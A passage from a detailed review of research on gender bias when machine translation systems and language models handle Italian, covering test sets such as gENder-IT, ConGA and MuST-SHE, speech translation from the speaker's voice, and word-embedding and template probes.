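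The increase also depended on how the model produced its text. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap reached 18.82 in the second round, then fell to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the model was also worse at the task overall, which may have narrowed the gap. The gap still grew, but less steadily, when the researchers started each round from a fresh copy of the model instead of the previous round's version.

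The experiment measured how well a model recognises occupations in English biographies, which have no equivalent of *i senatori* for a mixed group, so none of this is evidence about Italian. Testing the effect in Italian would require training successive models on machine-written Italian and counting how often each used the masculine for people of unknown gender. The training data would also need a realistic share of human text, since the invented example suggests that this share determines where the drift stops.

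## Tests of written translation from English into Italian

Translation from English is a good way to test what a program does when a person's gender is not specified. English can leave gender open where Italian often has to mark it, so readers can compare the two texts to see whether the program added a gender and which one.

WinoMT uses artificial sentences. For more natural material, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) built *gENder-IT* from 695 English sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations. They labelled nearly every noun and pronoun that referred to a person as feminine (F), masculine (M) or ambiguous (A), based only on the sentence itself. They did not count a name alone as evidence, because naming customs differ between cultures and a name may not match the pronouns someone uses. They made an exception for public figures such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

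Of the 950 labels, 622 (65%) were "ambiguous", but only 157 of the 695 sentences needed more than one Italian version. The "I" in "Why did I send her home?" is ambiguous, but one translation is enough because the Italian verb doesn't mark the speaker's gender. "I'd gone to see Pete" needs two, with *ero andato* or *ero andata*, because the participle agrees with the speaker. Each additional person can double the number of versions. A sentence about two nurses of unknown gender has at least four, since each nurse could be *infermiere* or *infermiera*.

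A program can therefore fail in two ways. It can add a gender that the English doesn't give. Any one such translation may well be right, so only the pattern over many sentences shows whether the program favours one gender. It can also get a stated gender wrong, for example by translating "classmate" as the masculine *compagno* when the English refers to the classmate as "she". That is a mistake regardless of how the program translates other sentences.

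### Counting added genders and wrong genders

*ConGA*, the labelling guidelines published in March 2026, distinguishes between these two failures. Rescigno and colleagues took the English sentences from gENder-IT, replaced the labels with their own, and had two programs translate the sentences into Italian. One was TowerInstruct, the small translation model that responded best to pronouns in the WinoMT tests. The other was mBART, an older program that was the most accurate overall of the three Manna and colleagues tested in 2025.

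In the Italian translations, a linguist labelled only the words whose form shows a person's gender, such as articles, adjectives and participles. The Italian labels do not include "ambiguous", so a word that shows no gender stays unlabelled. A masculine plural for a mixed or unknown group is labelled M, because the guidelines do not treat the masculine as a neutral default.

Each person or group in a sentence also has a number, which links the English words to the Italian ones. In one sentence, the speaker Lindsay Malloy (A1) explains that some people (A2) told Brendan (M3) that honesty would set him free, though they were already convinced of his guilt. Both programs used *liberato* ("freed") for Brendan, which matches the English, and *convinti* ("convinced") for his questioners, which is masculine where the English shows no gender. Nothing in the Italian shows Malloy's gender. A script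 compared the numbered labels in this way for every sentence.

| Gender in English | Gender in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Any | No matching label | 488 | 493 |

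When the programs gave an ambiguous person a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. In the WinoMT sentences with "they", TowerInstruct had used the masculine 75% of the time. The difference may be due to the sentences, because about half of those in WinoMT involve typically female occupations, while many of the ambiguous people in the talks are referred to only as "I", "you" or "they".

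Both programs also misgendered women more often than men. Among the women whose gender was marked in the Italian, TowerInstruct translated 7% as masculine (8 of 112) and mBART 22% (25 of 113). Neither program translated more than about 1% of the men as feminine. TowerInstruct made far fewer errors about women than mBART, but its masculine default was almost as strong when a sentence contained no clues to gender.

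In some of the errors, a program first got a gender right and then got it wrong. One sentence is about women who had to leave work when they married, because their husbands wouldn't let them work. Both programs wrote the feminine *sposate* ("married") and then used the masculine pronoun *li* for "them".

The 86% applies only to people who received a gender in Italian. The linguist labelled 909 ambiguous mentions in the English, but for each program the script matched only 250 ambiguous people with a gendered Italian word. The same person may be mentioned several times, so the share of ambiguous people who received a gender was higher than 250 in 909, but the Italian translations clearly often did not need to specify one.

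### How to read the precision scores

Rescigno and colleagues also report *precision*, the share of a program's gender labels that were correct. For masculine forms, it was only 31.8% for TowerInstruct and 28.9% for mBART, compared with 49.5% and 48.6% for feminine forms.

The calculation divides the correct masculine forms by all the masculine forms, including those for people whose gender is ambiguous. Rescigno and colleagues say that giving such a person a gender is not in itself an error, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of the masculine forms were mistakes. The calculation also seems to divide a number of people by a number of words. TowerInstruct produced 544 masculine words, but the table above accounts for only 396 people it translated as masculine. The other 148 words presumably referred to some of the same people again or had no match in the English.

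For people whose gender was stated in the English and marked in the Italian, 96% of TowerInstruct's masculine forms were correct (173 of 181), compared with 87% of mBART's (165 of 190).

*Recall*, the share of the gendered words in the English that the program reproduced, has a similar problem. TowerInstruct's recall was 48.6% for the masculine and 35.4% for the feminine, partly because Italian drops many of the pronouns that carry a label in English. The published table misprints the number of masculine labels in the English for TowerInstruct as 570 instead of 356. The recall of 48.6% is still correct, because it equals 173 divided by 356.

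Only one linguist labelled the sentences, so we don't know how often a second linguist would have agreed. TowerInstruct ran at a low temperature of 0.2, and Rescigno and colleagues have not yet tested whether a higher one would produce more feminine forms.

### Google, Bing and DeepL in 2019

The masculine default was already strong in commercial services. In *A Case Study of Natural Gender Phenomena in Translation*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2020) tested Google Translate, Bing Microsoft Translator and DeepL in November 2019. They entered 136 personality adjectives and 107 job titles as single words. They also put 30 nouns that are epicene in Italian, such as "pianist", into short sentences such as "I am a pianist", with and without an adjective. The table shows the percentage of Italian translations that were feminine.

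| English input | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single adjective | 37.3% | 1.5% | 22.8% |
| A single job title | 35.8% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| "I am a pianist" | 6.7% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "I am a beautiful pianist" | 43.3% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| The same with "efficient", "intelligent", "sad" or "famous" | 3.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |

Google looked the most balanced on single words because, since late 2018, it had shown both a feminine and a masculine translation for many of them. In whole sentences, where it gave only one translation, it used masculine forms more often than the other two systems. Showing both forms of single words had evidently not changed its default in sentences. By 2023, Bing also offered two versions for short ambiguous inputs, according to *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023).

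Adding the word "beautiful", which does not indicate the pianist's gender, raised the number of feminine translations from 2 to 13 out of 30 for Google and from 9 to 25 for DeepL. Bing changed *un pianista* to the feminine *una bellissima pianista*, but kept the masculine for a famous pianist, *un famoso pianista*. The effect resembles that of "pretty" and "handsome" in the WinoMT sentences, except that here the English did not specify gender.

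With only 30 nouns, a difference of one or two translations between services means little. The services have also changed a good deal since 2019, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Asking ChatGPT for every alternative

Unlike those services, a chatbot can follow an instruction to give more than one translation. In May and June 2023, Vanmassenhove tested this on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with the first 50 sentences of gENder-IT (*Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, 2024).

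The first prompt was only a request for an Italian translation. Only 5 of the 50 answers allowed for every valid gender. Three of these gave both forms, as in *voltato/a* ("turned"), and two happened to use wording that showed no gender. Two other answers got a stated gender wrong, and the remaining 43 lacked at least one alternative, nearly always a feminine one. The exceptions, where the masculine was missing, involved words such as "nurse" and "secretary", or names such as Vera.

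The figure of 5 in 50 overstates the problem. People who ask for a translation normally expect a single version, and a human translator who wrote only *il mio capo* for "my boss" would have failed the same test. The two errors are more serious, and both turned a female person into a male one. In one, a classmate called "she" in the English became *un compagno di classe*. The Italian omits the pronoun, so a reader of the translation could not notice the mistake. In the other, a daughter became *nostro figlio* ("our son"), but a later participle, *lasciata* ("left"), was still feminine.

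The second prompt asked for all possible gender alternatives, so omitting a feminine alternative was now a failure to follow the instruction. ChatGPT gave a complete and correct answer for 16 of the 50 sentences. Half of the answers still lacked a valid alternative, always a feminine one. For example, "pediatrician" appeared only as *dal pediatra*, not *dalla pediatra*.

Seventeen answers contained errors. When asked to translate a sentence about the speaker's mother, for example, ChatGPT offered versions about a father, a brother and a sister. It correctly translated "psychiatrist" as *uno psichiatra* and *una psichiatra*, but then added two versions with *un ginecologo* (a male gynaecologist). The model seems to have recognised that it should vary gender, but not which words could vary. It never suggested forms with the schwa or the asterisk, but Vanmassenhove had not specifically asked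 for gender-neutral forms.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and Vanmassenhove calls the experiment preliminary. The same prompt can also produce different answers when repeated. The design is still useful because it tests whether a model can recognise an ambiguity when someone points it out, which counting its default choices can't do.

### A search for stereotyped words

*Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues, 2025) investigates which words carry a gender stereotype and how translation changes it. The study used fastText, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, and a value of 1 means they point in the same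 direction.

The researchers linked words in a network according to these similarities, then compared each word (w) with "she" and "he":

gender direction of w = cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)

A positive score means the word is closer to "she" than to "he", and the score's absolute value gives the strength of the association. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.556 to "she" and 0.241 to "he", so its score is 0.315. After Google Translate had translated each word into Italian, the same calculation with *lei* and *lui* gave *infermiera* a score of 0.205.

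Their list had 333 English words, taken from earlier research on gender stereotypes. Of these, 69% were closer to "she", but only 45% of the translations were closer to *lei*. The researchers classified 157 of the English words as gender-neutral. Google translated 91 of these into masculine words, 32 into feminine words and 34 into neutral words.

This ratio of nearly three to one is weak evidence of bias about people, because the list also includes words for sports and objects. Among the words the researchers classified as gendered, "beard" counts as a masculine word that became feminine, because *barba* is a feminine noun.

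Scores for words that refer to people are also hard to interpret. In English, "architect" was closer to "she" than to "he" by 0.146, and "surgeon" by 0.072, contrary to the usual stereotype. The Italian score depends heavily on which ending Google chose, since *architetto* was closer to *lui* by 0.09 and *architetta* was closer to *lei* by 0.11.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the word vectors used to train translation systems. But they measured fastText's vectors and did not examine the internals of Google Translate, so the study can't show why Google Translate produced *architetto*. The method could be more useful for choosing words for a proper test, in which the words appear in sentences about people.

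### Hundreds of ambiguous occupations

A much broader test of ambiguous job titles exists for French and Greek. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 9,805 short English texts covering all 436 occupations in an international classification. Experts checked that none of the texts revealed the worker's gender. Six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5, then translated them.

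To measure the imbalance, the researchers compared the share of masculine translations (p) with a reference share (r):

score = (p − r) / r

If the reference is an equal split, r is 0.5, and the score runs from −1 (always feminine) through 0 (balanced) to 1 (always masculine). The reference can also be the actual share of men in the occupation. The choice matters because a system that translated 90% of plumbers as masculine might match the labour market but not an equal split. The score excludes translations that kept the gender open, which were fewer than 15% on average.

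Of Google's gendered translations, 96% were masculine in French and 98.5% in Greek, corresponding to scores of 0.92 and 0.97 against an equal split. The most balanced system, a version of the translation program NLLB, still used the masculine 83% of the time in French and 79% in Greek.

The results also help distinguish the masculine default from the effect of stereotypes. In French, Google used the masculine for 98% of translations of typically male occupations, 97.5% of neutral ones and 54.5% of typically female ones. If it had followed stereotypes alone, it should have used the masculine for about 50% of the neutral ones. The ratings of which occupations are typically male or female date from 1975, but so many neutral occupations are unlikely to have become strongly male since then.

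On average, the systems also gave 293 of the 436 occupations the same gender in every text, as one would expect from programs that always choose the most likely form. The genders they chose did not always match the labour market. For example, most systems used the masculine for specialised secretaries in more than 80% of the French texts, although women held over 90% of these jobs in France in 2023.

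The preferences in French and Greek were similar, with an average correlation of 0.76, so Italian may well follow the same pattern. This is a guess until someone runs the test in Italian, ideally with newer systems. The Italian tests of TowerInstruct, mBART and GPT-3.5 do not cover the leading models of late 2026 either.

The texts now exist in Italian. For *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), a language model translated them into eleven languages, with a masculine and a feminine version of each. One Italian pair begins *Il Professore ha tenuto* and *La Professoressa ha tenuto* ("The professor gave"). *GAMBIT+* uses the pairs to test ten automatic quality metrics, which are programs that score translations. Since the English does not show the professor's gender, both versions should get the same score.

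In every language, all ten metrics gave the two versions different scores on average. For English into Italian, the average gap was 22% of a metric's range, compared with about 12% for Finnish or Turkish into Italian. Much of that difference may come from a single metric, UvA-MT, which the organisers ran only on English. Its average gap was 104% of its range, which also suggests that the researchers underestimated the range. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem.

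Across all the languages together, the metrics mostly gave the masculine version higher scores, especially for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, but scored the feminine higher for a few such as childcare worker and midwife. The researchers do not report this comparison for each language separately. Developers use such scores to decide which translations and systems are better, so a metric that scores *il professore* higher could lead them to unintentionally choose a system that uses more masculine forms.

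### Whether a masculine translation is a mistake

Someone who thinks the masculine is neutral could object that these programs are simply writing standard Italian, which is a fair point for plurals. One sentence in gENder-IT mentions "the kids", and most Italians would write *i bambini*. Vanmassenhove and Monti accept this as correct but also provide a version with *le bambine*. For a sentence that calls Giovanni and Lucia good teachers, they give only the masculine *bravi insegnanti*, because no alternative is generally accepted.

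*ConGA* counts masculine plurals of this kind as evidence of bias, but on the Accademia della Crusca's view they are good translations. Rescigno and colleagues do not say how many of TowerInstruct's 215 added masculines were plurals. Counting singulars and plurals separately would show how many of the 215 could be defended on the Accademia's view.

The objection is weaker for sentences about individuals, such as "I am a pianist". It also doesn't explain why the services so often switched from the masculine when the pianist was described as beautiful.

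When a person's gender was ambiguous in the English, TowerInstruct used the masculine about six times as often as the feminine. Someone who considers the masculine neutral can accept that count without seeing a fault in it. There is less room to disagree about the errors. Together, the two programs made a woman or group of women masculine 33 times and a man feminine twice, and even the firmest defender of the masculine plural would not use *li* for a group of wives.

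## Speech translation and the gender of the speaker

When an English speaker says "I was tired", a conventional Italian translation has to be either *ero stanco* (masculine) or *ero stanca* (feminine). A program that translates written text often has no information about the speaker's gender, and usually writes the masculine. A speech translation program, which turns spoken English into written Italian, also receives a recording of the speaker's voice.

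The dispute over whether the masculine is neutral hardly matters here, because "I" refers to one particular person.

A *cascade* system first transcribes the English and then translates the transcript, so the translation step never receives the speaker's voice. A *direct* system translates the audio without transcribing it first, so it can use the voice.

### The MuST-SHE test set

To compare the two designs, *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MuST-SHE, a test set built from recordings of TED talks. Its first English–Italian version has 1,062 short segments, each with audio, a transcript and a translation. Every segment has at least one English word that shows no gender but has a masculine or feminine translation in Italian.

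In 560 of the segments (Category 1), the correct Italian form depends only on the speaker's gender. A woman's "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" becomes *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*. In the other 502 (Category 2), the correct form depends on the words spoken. When a man mentions a woman's "dearest friends, these older women", the friends are *amiche*, regardless of his voice. In about half of Category 2, the speaker and the person described differ in gender, so a program that always uses the speaker's gender gets those segments wrong.

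Each translation also has a second version with deliberately wrong gender forms, such as *Sono nato e cresciuto*, so a script can check which of the two forms a program produced. The usual score, *gender accuracy*, is the share of correct forms among the words that the program produced in either gender.

This leaves out many words, often 40% or more in Italian. But Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) read a sample of the missing cases for *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* and found that about two thirds were fluent translations that used a synonym or avoided gender. For example, the programs translated "paralyzed me" as *mi paralizzò*, which doesn't show the speaker's gender.

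In the first Italian results, the cascade used the feminine for about 32% of the scored words that referred to a woman speaking, and the direct system for about 50%. When the speaker was a man, they used the feminine for 23% and 13% of these words, respectively. The cascade translated without the speakers' voices, so its small difference between women and men must have come from what they said. In Category 2, where the speaker's voice doesn't help, the cascade did better on feminine forms (76% against 66%), probably because it was trained on far more text.

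More recent evidence also suggests that when the words of a sentence indicate someone's gender, gender errors come mainly from the component that produces the translation. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared 22 systems on WinoST, which *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego, 2020) introduced as a spoken version of the WinoMT sentences. Cascades that used the general-purpose model Gemma3 had large gaps between their results for masculine and feminine. The gaps were much smaller in cascades that used Tower+, a specialised translation model.

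### How much newer programs use the voice

A high score for masculine forms can mean that a program writes the masculine for everyone. The table therefore compares how often four direct systems write the feminine for women and for men, using Category 1 in Italian.

| Program | Feminine for women (correct) | Masculine for men (correct) | Feminine for men (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77.09% | 94.40% | 5.60% |
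| Conformer | 46.38% | 75.76% | 24.24% |
| ZeroSwot | 46.18% | 77.87% | 22.13% |
| SeamlessM4T | 13.30% | 91.36% | 8.64% |

The first two rows come from *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, which leaves out articles. The last two come from *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025).

SeamlessM4T used the feminine almost as rarely for women as for men, so the speaker's voice made very little difference to its output. Overall, though, it translated better than the Transformer, an older and smaller program, and ZeroSwot translated better than both.

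Fucci and colleagues trace the problem to how these newer systems work. SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot connect a speech component to a text translation program through an *adapter*, which converts the processed audio into a form the text program can use. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to tell from a program's internal numbers whether the speaker goes by "she" or "he". On the Italian test, the probe scored 96 out of 100 for the Transformer. It scored 89 before the adapter and 61 after it for ZeroSwot, and 71 before and 56 after for SeamlessM4T. The adapters seem to discard much of the information about gender, perhaps because translating text doesn't require the sound of a voice.

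Across the three programs and three target languages, the probe's scores correlated almost perfectly with gender accuracy (R² = 0.99). The correlation is based on only nine data points and does not prove that the programs used the information the probe detected.

Speech translation programs can also pick up gender errors from the text translation programs used to train them. Gaido and colleagues trained a speech program to imitate a text program that got only 16% of feminine forms right in Italian. The speech program got 21% right, rising to 34% after further training without the text program. Developers may have to use machine translations for training because large collections of translated speech are scarce. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) used about 75,000 hours of English speech, which Microsoft's translation service translated into Italian.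 Where the speaker's gender was known, 68% of the recordings were of men.

General-purpose audio models can also misjudge a speaker's gender, even though they process the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave five models first-person passages on stereotypically male, female or neutral topics, each read by both a male and a female synthetic voice. The topic influenced all five models' answers when they were asked for the speaker's gender. The worst model was wrong 90% of the time when the topic's stereotype clashed with the voice's gender, and 2% of the time when they matched. The study covered English, Spanish and Mandarin, and didn't test whether these judgements affect gendered endings in a translation.

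### Training data, decoder and audio

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (November 2025) examines why a direct system chooses one gender over the other. The researchers asked whether the system copies the gender each word usually has in its training data, whether it has a more general preference for one gender, and what information it uses from the audio. They studied two models with different designs, a Transformer and a Conformer. Both were trained only on MuST-C, the collection of TED talks behind MuST-SHE, so the researchers could count the words in the training text.

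Nearly every word in that text was more common in the masculine, including 140 of the 152 words that the Transformer wrote in the feminine. The researchers conclude that the programs learn that the masculine is more common overall, rather than learning a gender for each word. But so few words were more common in the feminine that a word's own frequency could still have some influence.

For the second question, they separated the program's two main parts. The *encoder* processes the audio, and the *decoder* writes the Italian, using the encoder's output and the words already written. The researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros and measured how strongly the decoder alone preferred the masculine:

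masculine preference = p(masculine) / (p(masculine) + p(feminine))

The decoder's preference for the masculine averaged 0.73 in the Transformer and 0.64 in the Conformer, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The masculine share of the same words in the training text averaged 0.68. For *diventato* ("become"), the masculine share was 0.57, while the Transformer's decoder had a preference of 0.85. With a woman's voice as input, the complete model gave the feminine *diventata* a share of 0.99.

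Such reversals were common. For 106 of the 152 feminine words the Transformer wrote, its decoder alone favored the masculine. The Conformer's decoder was less biased, but it had more influence on the output. The correlation between the decoder's gender bias and the complete program's was 0.62 for the Conformer and 0.47 for the Transformer. The Transformer did better for female speakers despite its more biased decoder, because it made more use of the audio.

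The decoder's preference may not measure only bias, because the words already written stay in place during the test. If the program has just written the feminine *nata* ("born"), the decoder may be more likely to continue with the feminine *cresciuta*.

### Deleting parts of the recording

To find out what the programs use in the audio, the researchers used a method that Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) had presented in *The Unheard Alternative* two months earlier. It starts from a *spectrogram*, a picture of a recording that shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. The method hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records how this changes the probabilities of two competing words, such as *curiosa* and *curioso* for "curious".

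Hiding part of a recording may make the whole word harder to translate without affecting its gender. To separate the two effects, Conti and colleagues compare the chosen form's share of the two probabilities before (p) and after (p′) the deletion:

score = p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(other)) − p′(chosen) / (p′(chosen) + p′(other))

If *curiosa* starts with a probability of 0.60 and *curioso* with 0.02, the feminine share is 97%. A deletion that makes both ten times less likely leaves the share at 97% and scores zero. A deletion that makes both equally likely lowers the share to 50% and scores 0.47. Averaging the scores shows which parts of the recording favoured the feminine.

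The researchers then deleted the highest-scoring parts and checked whether the translation changed gender. With the Transformer in Italian, deleting the top 5% changed more than 60% of feminine words to masculine, counting only cases where the program still produced one of the two forms. The share of masculine words that changed to feminine was about 40% or less, even when the researchers deleted more.

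A masculine default would explain this difference. If the program writes feminine forms only when it finds evidence for them in the voice, removing that evidence should make it write masculine forms instead. But if it wrote masculine forms only because it found no such evidence, there is nothing to remove.

Conti and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. The Transformer's results support it, since its decoder favored the masculine when it had no audio. The Conformer's results are less clear because 30% to 60% of words changed in each direction after a 10% deletion. The Conformer was much less accurate even before the deletion and may have relied less on the voice. Deletion also damages the translation as a whole. After a 10% deletion, the Transformer produced one of the two Italian forms in only a little over 20% of cases, so the percentages describe a minority of the original words.

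*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* used the same method to find which sounds mattered. The first two *formants*, resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers, scored highest, although researchers had assumed that programs relied on pitch. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every deletion that changed the gender also removed some of the pitch range. The study concludes that altering pitch alone would probably not be enough to disguise a speaker's gender.

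For the Transformer, "I" scored as the most important word in 46% of the Italian examples that changed gender, compared with 33% of all examples. "I" shows no gender in writing, but a spoken "I" includes the sound of the voice, and the Transformer seems to use it much as a text program uses "she". The Conformer showed little sign of this, since words such as "I", "my" and "me" scored highest in about 20% of its Italian examples whether or not the gender changed.

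Both programs are small and perform well below the best current systems. The researchers chose them because developers of larger programs rarely publish their training data. The researchers also did not test language models that accept speech.

### How programs cut up words

Translation programs usually produce text in pieces of words. The standard method for building these pieces, *byte-pair encoding*, repeatedly joins characters that often occur together, so common words tend to stay whole and rarer ones are split. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021), in *How to Split*, found that this could put feminine forms at a disadvantage. The masculine *chiesto* ("asked") appeared 884 times in their training text and stayed whole, while the feminine *chiesta* appeared 36 times and was split into *chie* and *sta*.

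One study compared five ways of dividing words in otherwise identical translation programs. In Italian, the program using byte-pair encoding got 33% of women's first-person forms right, while one that wrote a character at a time got 48%. The character-based program was slightly worse at translation overall, scoring 21.0 against 21.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Training one program to write in both ways raised feminine accuracy to 52% and BLEU to 22.3, but masculine accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84%.

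The number of pieces alone does not explain the results. In French, byte-pair encoding added fewer extra pieces to feminine words than the other methods did, but it was among the worst at producing them. The researchers suspect that programs learn gender more easily when the ending is a separate unit. Splitting a word into characters always separates the final *-a* of *chiesta*, while the piece *sta* combines it with part of the stem.

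*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that text translation systems also tend to split feminine job titles into more pieces than masculine ones, probably because the feminine titles are rarer in the training text. Better splitting would therefore address only part of the problem.

### Guessing from the voice or asking the speaker

A program that relies on the voice will misgender some people. Gaido and colleagues mention transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. In *How to Split*, they also object that the practice reduces gender to stereotypes about how women and men should sound.

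MuST-SHE can't measure how often this happens, because its speakers' voices match the gender they use. A program can even raise its score by guessing gender better from voices. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) imitated a mismatch by treating the translations with the wrong gender as correct. When the correct forms for a male voice were feminine, an ordinary direct system got only 26% of them right, averaged over Spanish, French and Italian.

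A program that ignores the speaker's voice can still be biased. SeamlessM4T barely used the voice and gave most women masculine forms. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) similarly warns that models that can't perceive gender may choose pronouns arbitrarily. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that voice information helped women in their 2025 tests but do not recommend using it to assign gender.

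The most developed alternative is to let speakers decide which gender the translation uses for them. In 2020, Gaido and colleagues took each speaker's gender from the pronouns in their TED profile and tried two ways of using it. The first gave a single program a "female" or "male" label with the audio. The second used two programs, one trained further on women's talks and one on men's.

| Italian result | No gender information | Label | Specialised programs |
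|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine forms correct | 33.6% | 69.8% | 79.8% |
| Masculine forms correct | 80.5% | 63.7% | 95.1% |
| Feminine correct with a male voice | not tested | 45.8% | 64.6% |
| Masculine correct with a female voice | not tested | 38.2% | 94.2% |

The gender label helped women, but the program still relied partly on the speaker's voice, so it often failed the people who most need the label to override their voice. The specialised programs did much better, though a male voice still lowered their accuracy on feminine forms.

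Fucci and colleagues found a way to avoid retraining the speech program. They trained one small language model on first-person sentences with feminine forms and another on sentences with masculine forms. The system uses whichever model matches the speaker's choice and picks the translation with the highest value of:

log p(speech program) − a × log p(decoder alone) + b × log p(chosen model)

The second term reduces the influence of the decoder's preference, and the third adds the preference of the chosen model. The weights a and b balance gender accuracy against translation quality. In Italian, feminine accuracy rose from 49.5% to 74.9% and masculine accuracy from 77.3% to 84.9%. For male voices that had to be translated with feminine forms, the average across the three languages rose from 26% to 58%. The unoptimised version generated text about 40% more slowly.

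Declaring a gender is practical for a lecturer or the owner of a phone, but less so for a stranger whose words the phone is translating. In that case, a program could use neutral wording instead of guessing, but both methods above offer only masculine and feminine forms. The MuST-C training data included just one speaker who used "they", and its Italian translations did not use gender-neutral strategies.

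## How language models link roles to gender when they work in Italian

When a chatbot answers an Italian question in Italian, researchers cannot check the answer against an English original to see whether the chatbot added a gender. Instead, they have to control the question and look for a pattern across many answers.

### Telling a default from a stereotype

One method is to count the gendered forms in text that models write freely. Suppose three models each write 100 short stories about an engineer and 100 about a nurse. The prompt can't use *un ingegnere*, which is already masculine, but it could ask for a story about *chi progetta ponti* ("someone who designs bridges"). The invented results below show how many characters were masculine.

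| Model | Engineers | Nurses | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 95 | 65 | 80 | 30 |

Model A has a masculine default and no stereotype, model B has a stereotype and no default, and model C has both. The default shows up in the average across roles, and the stereotype in the difference between roles. Researchers could not distinguish A from B by testing only the word for engineers.

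Researchers can also give a model a sentence with a gap, called a template, and compare the probabilities of the words that could fill the gap. With older systems, they often compared word vectors, the method that Mohammadi and colleagues applied to Google Translate's output.

### Word vectors and the masculine ending

Biasion, Fabris and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Italian Word Embeddings*, measured whether the vector of a job title was closer to male or female words. Their simplest score subtracts a word's similarity to *lei* ("she") from its similarity to *lui* ("he"), so a positive score means the word is closer to *lui*.

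Italian grammar interferes with this measurement. *Medico* ("doctor") usually appears with masculine adjectives and participles, and so does *lui*, so their vectors would be similar even if Italians had no beliefs about the gender of doctors. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) found that nouns for things also have more similar vectors when they share a grammatical gender.

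Biasion and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores of the masculine and feminine forms. For example, the scores that Mohammadi and colleagues published for *architetto* and *architetta* average −0.01, which is almost exactly balanced.

For 31 jobs, the scores had a correlation of −0.63 with the percentage of women in each job in Italy, so the titles of jobs with more women tended to be closer to the female words. For the same jobs in English, the correlation was −0.83. The Italian figure may be slightly off because Biasion and colleagues seem to have used only the masculine forms *medico*, *ingegnere*, *architetto* and *notaio* ("notary"), though all four have feminine forms.

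They also found that changing a title from feminine to masculine moved its score by 0.41 on average, while going from the job with the lowest share of women to the one with the highest moved it by only 0.23. After they removed from every vector the component that best separated 138 pairs such as *caro* and *cara* ("dear"), the first figure fell to 0.22 and the second to 0.20.

Grammar may also have hidden a stereotype about school subjects. In English, words for sciences were much closer to male words than words for the arts were, with an effect size of 1.42. In Italian the effect size was −0.17, which shows no stereotype. The researchers suspect this is because all seven science words, such as *fisica* ("physics"), are feminine. But five of the seven arts words are feminine too, so this can only be part of the explanation. Correcting for grammar raised the effect size to 0.73, which is in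 the direction of the stereotype but not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Averaging the two forms removes any masculine default from the result, but the default could still matter in practice. Biasion and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that when a recruiter searches for *psicologo* ("psychologist") and means a psychologist of any gender, the masculine word might match men's CVs better than equally good CVs from women.

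### Jobs "for a man"

*Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models for the Italian Language* (Ruzzetti, Onorati and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities of *uomo* ("man") and *donna* ("woman") in the template *X è una professione da …* ("X is a job for a …") for 171 jobs. To keep rare feminine titles from skewing the results, the researchers added up the probabilities after both forms of each title, such as *imprenditore* and *imprenditrice* ("entrepreneur").

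The largest BLOOM model assigned *uomo* a higher probability for all 171 jobs, and the larger of two Llama models did so for 99% of them. The share ranged from 57% to 94% across the five XGLM models and was only 43% for GePpeTto, a small Italian model.

Ruzzetti and colleagues treat a score of 50% as unbiased and a score close to 100% as a sign of a strong stereotype. However, they chose only jobs in which men greatly outnumber women, so a model that preferred *uomo* for every job, including midwife, would also score 100%. Their test therefore can't separate a stereotype from a general preference for the word *uomo*.

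A later test by some of the same researchers avoids this problem. In *Measuring bias in Instruction-Following models with ItaP-AT for the Italian Language*, Onorati, Venditti and colleagues (2024) asked five models questions such as whether a male or a female student would more enjoy a lesson on a given subject. A stereotyped answer counts as +1, the opposite as −1 and any other answer as 0. A model that always named the male student would score zero, because its answers about mathematics and the arts would cancel out.

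LLaMAntino, an Italian version of Llama 3, showed a moderate stereotype, scoring 0.34 for mathematics against the arts and 0.35 for science against the arts. Minerva, a model developed for Italian, scored only 0.08 for mathematics, but it gave one gender in 62% of its answers and the other in 12%. Llama 2 scored −0.05, and 81% of its answers were errors. Onorati and colleagues warn that a model can score near zero because it does not understand the question.

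### Hurtful completions and missing ones

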